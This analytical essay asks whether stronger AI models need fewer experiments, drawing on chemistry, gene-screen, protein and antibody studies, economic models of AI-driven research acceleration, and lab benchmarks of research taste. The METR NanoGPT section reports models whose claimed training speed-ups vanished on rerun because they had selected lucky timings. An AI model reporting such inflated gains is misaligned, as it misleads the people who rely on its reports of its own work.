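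Recalling published yields helps a chemist repeat a known reaction. MacKnight and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to run searches on unmeasured reactions to show that the saving extends to new ones.

### Whether the models learn from the results

A model could do well in these searches from prior knowledge, without using its experimental results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by giving models false results. The main task was to find genes that, when switched off, affect a particular trait of a cell. The proposer chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, or 640 of more than 18,000 in total. A gene counted as a hit if its measured effect exceeded a threshold.

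The researchers used BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing system that puts all earlier results in the model's prompt. They compared a version that had the true results in the prompt with one that had the results shuffled among the genes, which removed any information about which genes mattered. The table shows the average number of hits in each screen, summed over five screens with 3,200 tests in total.

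| Proposer | Hits, true results | Hits, shuffled results | Tests per hit, true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 | 12 |
| Random choice | 152 | – | 21 |

Shuffling the results didn't reduce the number of hits for any of the three models. The small increases are probably due to chance, since each figure comes from five runs per screen. Claude needed about half as many tests per hit as Qwen, and this advantage must have come from its prior, because it was just as large when the results were shuffled.

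This finding may not apply to newer models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) removed the labels that identify which genes were hits, and every language model tested did worse, so all of them had been using the feedback. The paper also cites a study by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from experimental results.

The two tests used different types of feedback as well as different models, but the feedback probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because a model that relies on results should do at least as badly with false results as with missing ones. More capable models are a likelier explanation. Even so, the language models in *Biology-in-the-loop* gained less from feedback than AssayFormer, a system trained specifically to choose experiments from earlier results, and they found fewer hits.

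A model may also interpret a result correctly but choose the next experiment poorly. In a benchmark on reaction systems, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that weaker models can update their beliefs and tell hypotheses apart, but struggle to design experiments that would distinguish them. If stronger models are better at designing these experiments, that could reduce the number of evaluations they need, in addition to any reduction from their priors.

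MacKnight and colleagues didn't include a test with shuffled results, so their searches don't show how much the models learned. Learning may be easier in these searches than in the gene screens, because the model reads at most 20 results and chooses one experiment at a time.

### Combining a model with a statistical method

If a model has useful prior knowledge but learns poorly from results, it could choose where to start and leave the rest to a statistical method. Gupta and colleagues built a simple system of this kind. In each round, the language model chooses five genes, and the system fills the batch of 128 with untested genes that resemble them, based on a separate numerical description of each gene. The model receives the results before choosing the next five.

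The table compares this hybrid with a version of BioDiscoveryAgent that can look up similar genes but lets the model choose the whole batch. The figures are again total hits from 3,200 tests.

| Model | Model chooses the batch | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 173 | 398 |
| GPT-4o mini | 194 | 426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 437 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 247 | 412 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 293 | 416 |

When the model chose every gene, Claude found about 70 percent more hits than the weakest model. With the hybrid, the gap almost disappeared, and the small Llama model found the most. Changing the search method saved more tests than changing the model. Switching Llama to the hybrid cut the number of tests per hit from about 14 to 7, while replacing Llama with Claude in the original system would have cut it only to 11.

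The language model still contributed something. In a variant where the models gave no explanations, Claude's hybrid found 454 hits, compared with 240 when the system picked the five central genes at random. But a linear bandit, a purely statistical method that fits a linear formula to the results and favours genes that look promising or uncertain, found 421, about as many as most of the hybrids. A Gaussian process, another standard method, found only 241, and 139 of those came from a single screen, so statistical methods weren't reliably better either.

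The choice of model mattered more when Gupta and colleagues searched for molecules with useful properties. Among 1,128 molecules tested for solubility in water, the hybrid found 64 hits with Claude 4 Sonnet but only 22 with Llama, fewer than the 29 from random choice. The linear bandit found 76. They point out that a model's training data covers most human genes, but there are far too many possible molecules for it to include much about each one.

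*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes several other hybrids that combine language models with Bayesian optimization more closely. LLAMBO uses a language model to suggest good starting points, and later to propose candidates based on earlier results. CAKE uses one to design the kernel, the formula the statistical method uses to measure how similar two candidates are. The paper's own system feeds the model's changing preferences into the search throughout. If a model only has a good prior, using it to choose the starting points should capture most of its value, as in πBO, where the prior's influence fades as results come in. Using the model throughout the search adds more only if it also learns from the results.

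### Tens of thousands of protein recipes

The best-known live experiment comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. They wanted to reduce the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. The search took six rounds over six months, and the team changed much of the set-up during that time.

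| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 works without earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 sees the first results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | More ingredients, following GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, web access, analysis tools and the paper with the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar set-up to round 3 |
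| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for selecting designs |

The rounds in the table add up to 28,008 mixtures, but the paper gives 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 for the whole project. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

GPT-5's designs don't account for all of that reduction. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier record mixture, and the automated workflow added fixed, smaller amounts of both to every reaction. It used 25 percent cell extract by volume, down from 30 percent in the record mixture, and 5 units of DNA instead of about 8.7. By the paper's figures, these changes alone would have lowered the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram if the yield had stayed the same. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that kept the yield up with less extract and DNA, and the yield rose by 27 percent.

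Performance jumped in round 3, when GPT-5 received the paper reporting the previous record. The team introduced better DNA, better cell extract and new software tools in the same round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Another laboratory measured the previous record, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.

GPT-5 did show useful prior knowledge. Before it had access to the record paper, it suggested several ingredients important to that record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. It probably didn't learn this from the paper during training, because the preprint appeared only six days before GPT-5's release.

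The project is much better evidence of more automation than of fewer experiments. Smith and colleagues didn't test a weaker model, a statistical method or random choice under the same conditions, so the number of mixtures GPT-5 needed has no baseline. They stress the scale of the work, which they believe would have been impossible without an autonomous laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise presents slow iteration as the bottleneck that such laboratories remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

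The team tested one way to save experiments. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Higher scores didn't clearly go with better results, since the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. The cost also kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the team selected valid designs without scoring them.

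Results from the small screening wells were an imperfect guide to the final results. The laboratory screened mixtures on 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from larger tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures in the paper, the two that were cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields on the plates. A proposer very good at raising yields on plates could therefore miss the best mixture for tubes.

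A comparison within the same laboratory would show whether GPT-5 saves experiments. GPT-5, a weaker model and Bayesian optimization could each choose 1,000 mixtures to test, with the same ingredients, information and cell extract. The 3,000 mixtures would be less than a tenth of the number the project used.

### Antibodies from twenty designs

Antibody design is a clearer case of a better generative model reducing the number of experiments. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a specific target, and many drugs are antibodies. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), from the company Chai Discovery, describes Chai-2, a generative model for molecular design that proposes antibodies before seeing any experimental results for the target.

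Chai Discovery tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets. It reports that about 16 percent of the designs attached to their target and half of the targets had at least one success. The company says this hit rate is more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods. If so, one success takes about 6 designs on average, compared with more than 600 before.

The average covers targets with very different hit rates. If every design had a 16 percent chance of success, 20 designs would produce at least one success for 97 percent of the targets, but they did so for only half. The failed targets may need far more than 20 designs. Recall is a smaller concern here than in the chemistry tests, because none of the targets had a known antibody structure in the main public database of protein structures.

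Chai Discovery developed Chai-2, reported the results, and compared them with rates from earlier work on other targets. The hundredfold figure is therefore less certain than if two models had been tested on the same targets, but differences between targets are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The result also doesn't show that a stronger general language model would achieve the same saving, because Chai-2 is a specialised model.

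### What a better hit rate leaves unchanged

None of these improvements makes an individual experiment faster. The protein reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, whether GPT-5 or a person had designed them. Chai Discovery reports going from design to laboratory test in less than two weeks. Once 20 designs fit in one round, a higher hit rate saves materials but hardly any time.

Incubation isn't always the slowest part. The protein project took six months, but its six rounds of experiments would have needed only about five days of incubation if all the plates in each round had incubated together. Much of the remaining time probably went into preparing ingredients, waiting for machines and improving the procedure. Better designs would shorten those steps only if they led to fewer plates or rounds.

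Before an antibody that attaches to its target can become a drug, developers also have to find out whether it has the intended effect, whether they can manufacture it, and whether it is safe in animals and people. It can fail any of these tests, and a model trained to design antibodies that attach well may not make those failures less likely. If finding the antibody takes one year of a ten-year programme, cutting that year by 90 percent shortens the programme by only 9 percent.

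The number of patients a clinical trial needs, like the number of repeated measurements in the laboratory, doesn't depend on how many designs it took to find the drug. If 30 percent of patients recover without a new drug and 40 percent recover with it, a trial needs about 350 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the trial measures recovery after a year, it also has to follow each patient for that long.

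## Machine-learning experiments that cost computing time

In machine-learning research, an evaluation is often a training run. A researcher changes the training code, trains a model with it, and measures how fast or how well the model learned. Runs vary widely in price. NanoGPT is a small language model that people compete to train quickly, and one run takes about 85 seconds on eight graphics processors. If each processor rents for 3 dollars an hour, the run costs 57 cents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the effect of a new training method on a leading model may become clear only after millions of dollars of computing.

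*Research taste* is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. One way to measure it is progress per experiment, which equals the fraction of experiments that succeed times the average gain from a success. If the average gain stays the same, a researcher who succeeds twice as often needs half as many experiments for the same progress. The claim that better AI researchers need fewer experiments is therefore a special case of the claim that stronger proposers need fewer evaluations, in which each evaluation is a training run.

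Whether stronger models need fewer evaluations matters more in machine-learning research than in circle packing, because the search can produce a model that is better at proposing experiments. If AI systems improve the training of their successors, and the successors are better researchers, progress could speed itself up. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this.

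### How scarce experiments can cap progress

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research output with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity σ measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so labour can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of experiments limits output however much labour there is.

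The table gives an example with γ = 0.5 and an original output of 1. In the second and third columns, the number of experiments stays fixed while labour grows. The last two columns show the share of the original experiments needed to keep output at 1.

| Research labour | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 | Experiments needed, σ = 0.5 | Experiments needed, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
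| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 67% | 34% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.25 | 57% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 | 53% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 | 50% | 0% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output never reaches 2, and no amount of labour can save more than half of the experiments. At an elasticity of 2, four times the labour would make experiments unnecessary. Experiments can't become unnecessary in a field where somebody has to check whether an idea works, so an elasticity this high could hold only over a limited range.

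### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. The estimate of σ was 2.58, based on 27 data points, each covering one company in one year.

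Their second version counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing. As those models grow, each experiment uses more computing, so the same computing budget allows fewer of them. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

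The two versions have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu define as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. If σ is above 1, AI labour could cause an explosion even with a fixed amount of computing, as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

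Both estimates are fragile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1, which indicates substitutes, to below 1, which indicates complements, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to show which is correct.

The second estimate depends on a guess about how companies divide their computing. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of the split at OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-sized experiments. It also makes research computing proportional to training computing, which the second regression already controls for. The estimate therefore reflects only how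 staff numbers varied with prices at a given amount of training computing.

Other figures for the split are very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

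### Whether taste acts like more labour or more experiments

In the formula, a better researcher counts as more labour. But if taste is progress per experiment, better taste could multiply the value of every experiment and so raise the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models taste in this way. Research effort equals research taste times the number of experiments per unit of time. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

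dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort,

where β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Suppose each doubling of effective computing (training computing times software efficiency) brings m doublings of taste. With a fixed supply of computing, each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^(m−β). If m is larger than β, progress accelerates through taste alone, without any increase in experiments.

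The best argument for a limit on how much stronger models can save is that better selection can only eliminate wasted experiments. If one experiment in 20 succeeds, perfect selection still needs one run per improvement, so it cuts the number of runs by at most a factor of 20. Confirming each improvement takes more runs. Any other savings must come from larger improvements or from experiments that use less computing time, and full-sized experiments need more computing time as the leading models grow.

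Good researchers also reduce the computing time experiments need and find larger improvements. Whitfill and Wu mention more careful design and the use of small runs to plan large ones. A researcher might also test several changes in one run, or find one change worth ten ordinary ones. The size of an improvement has no fixed limit, unlike the hit rate (the share of tested changes that help), which can't exceed 1. For better research taste to keep speeding up progress, AI systems would therefore need to find better kinds of improvement, as well as waste fewer runs on bad ones.

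Doing the work faster and choosing better experiments also have different effects on elapsed time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Suppose a project spends 40 percent of its time on coding and analysis and 60 percent waiting for training runs. Instant coding and analysis would make it only 1.7 times as fast. If the AI also chose experiments well enough to need half as many runs, the project would be 3.3 times as fast.

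*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses when AI thinking can replace human thinking, but it explicitly leaves out the possibility that a lack of computing power for experiments stops an intelligence explosion.

### How much each new model would have to help

Without choosing a formula, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research effort a company gets from each step up in AI capability, whatever the mechanism. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

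In one mathematical model of AI progress, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return on research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown roughly threefold a year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain. The third is the proportional increase in research effort per index point. For the product to exceed 1, this increase must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

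For a rough comparison with reality, the paper uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, that gain is about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research. An engineer who writes code four times faster but waits for the same training runs doesn't make four times as much progress. But 9 percent is an average over the period, and they think the gain per point is rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI found the work more valuable than before, but without the starting share it is little evidence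 of how far AI labour has replaced experiments.

### What the laboratories' own tests measure

For each new model, Anthropic runs a test that resembles a small search. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

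This is strong evidence that newer models reach better final results on this task, but Anthropic doesn't say how many versions each model tried, whereas Evo-Bench capped every model at 20 iterations. Mythos Preview could have needed fewer runs than Opus 4 to reach a 3-fold speed-up, or it could have kept going for much longer. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the speed-up doesn't represent a real-world gain in training speed.

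METR's test on NanoGPT started from the 78th record in the public competition, which left much less room for improvement. Six models each made one long attempt, with up to 10,000 dollars to spend over five days on model calls and graphics processors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their final programs again, because the models had selected lucky timings. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and a model that proposes better changes doesn't remove the need for this confirmation.

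The newer models therefore got further on a similar budget, but METR plots their progress against dollars instead of training runs. A related note, METR (2026), defines the spending an agent needs to reach a given score, the cost version of evaluations to target. This measure helps a company choose between people and AI, but it combines the costs of the model and its experiments. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts.

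Comparing the agents with people gives a better idea of their taste in experiments. Two leading contributors to the competition, who set 25 records between them, each spent about 3,000 to 4,000 dollars on computing for all their records, an average of 240 to 320 dollars per record. METR estimates that the best agents achieved the equivalent of one or two human contributions. If an agent spent most of its 10,000 dollars, its experiments cost more than ten times as much per contribution as a person's. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, which gave agents little reason to save runs because they had continuous access to 32 processors. But GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 variants that mostly adjusted the same few settings. One of the human contributors told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing.

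*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Their hit rate is high on easy improvements and almost zero on the rest, so more spending yields little once the easy ones are gone. METR's findings fit this for the older models, whose results soon stopped improving. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining a similar amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. At that rate, each further gain still takes about twice as many experiments, or twice as much money, as the one before.

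### Can models choose the next experiment?

Anthropic has tested this choice more directly. It collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers, working with Claude in early 2026, took an unproductive detour. Each model was given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64 percent.

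The selection favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. So the 64 percent doesn't mean Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 percent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments, although each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues list the rise among the best evidence for acceleration. But the score is a judge's opinion of a suggestion, and a suggestion can look good in hindsight without reducing the number of runs.

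Anthropic also built a benchmark called TASTE from AI safety research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Safety researchers scored the proposals, and the benchmark keeps the 92 pairs where their preferences were clearest. A model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Scores range from about 41 percent, no better than chance, to 60 percent for Claude Fable 5, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced researchers. With only 92 pairs, even 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' opinions before anyone runs the experiments, so a model that disagreed with them because its judgment was better would score badly.

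These tests measure a narrower skill than the one in the economic models. Choosing between two suggestions is easier than thinking of a good experiment, and neither test follows a project to its result.

### Agents that gave up on ideas too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects based on the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked the original authors to review the agents' answers. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and graphics processors for experiments.

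The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the conclusions unsupported. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems.

The failures had little to do with a shortage of evaluations. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. The agent on the persona project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

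An agent that drops each idea after a test with 10 measurements per group, instead of the 63 that the noise formula requires, uses few evaluations per idea. But such a test misses a difference of half a standard deviation about 80 percent of the time, so the agent discards most good ideas of that size. A low number of experiments can therefore be a sign of poor judgment. The relevant count is the number of experiments needed to reach a correct answer, which these agents never did.

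Two projects are too few to measure how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. They also criticised the writing, which has little to do with choosing experiments. But the evidence that the agents abandoned ideas early comes from their logs, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

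### Small runs as stand-ins for large ones

Researchers usually test ideas on small models first and assume that what helps there will also help a large one. Whitfill and Wu represent the benefit of this with a factor x, which multiplies the number of experiments a company can run with its computing budget. If a run at a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-sized result accurately, x is 1,000.

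The saving is much smaller when small runs predict full-sized results imperfectly. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 ideas help at full size, and small runs pass 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the useless ones. The 1,000 small runs together use as much computing time as one full-sized run, and about 58 ideas go on to a full-sized test, eight of them good. Each success then takes the computing time of about 7.3 full-sized runs, compared with 100 without small runs. This is a 14-fold saving, even though each small run uses a thousandth of the computing time of a full-sized one. Reducing the computing time of the small runs further would hardly help, because most of the remaining time goes to full-sized tests of useless ideas that passed.

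Small runs can also miss good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements in algorithms have raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over four years, that would be a 5-fold gain at small scale and a 39-fold gain at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

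where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the computing used for training. With T = 10, algorithms of quality 10 and 100 both give a capability of 100, so a small run can't tell them apart. With T = 1,000, the better algorithm gives ten times the capability.

Some results from small-scale experiments have carried over to larger models better than others. METR notes that Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from work on NanoGPT and has since spread widely. In another project, Anthropic had Claude agents work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about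 $18,000. But Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The agents' NanoGPT improvements may not transfer well either. The competition's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but called them mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. An agent that optimises a small run for long enough tends to find changes that suit only that run, as Smith's DNA-motif agents did with their small synthetic data set.

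If x rises as AI systems improve, it could change whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because better researchers would get more information from the same computing. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x doesn't change this. In the example above, a model that could recognise half of the false successes from the small runs would reduce the computing needed per improvement from 7.3 to 4.2 full-sized runs. To measure this gain, a company could ask several models to predict, from the same small runs, which changes will work at full size, and then run every change at that size.
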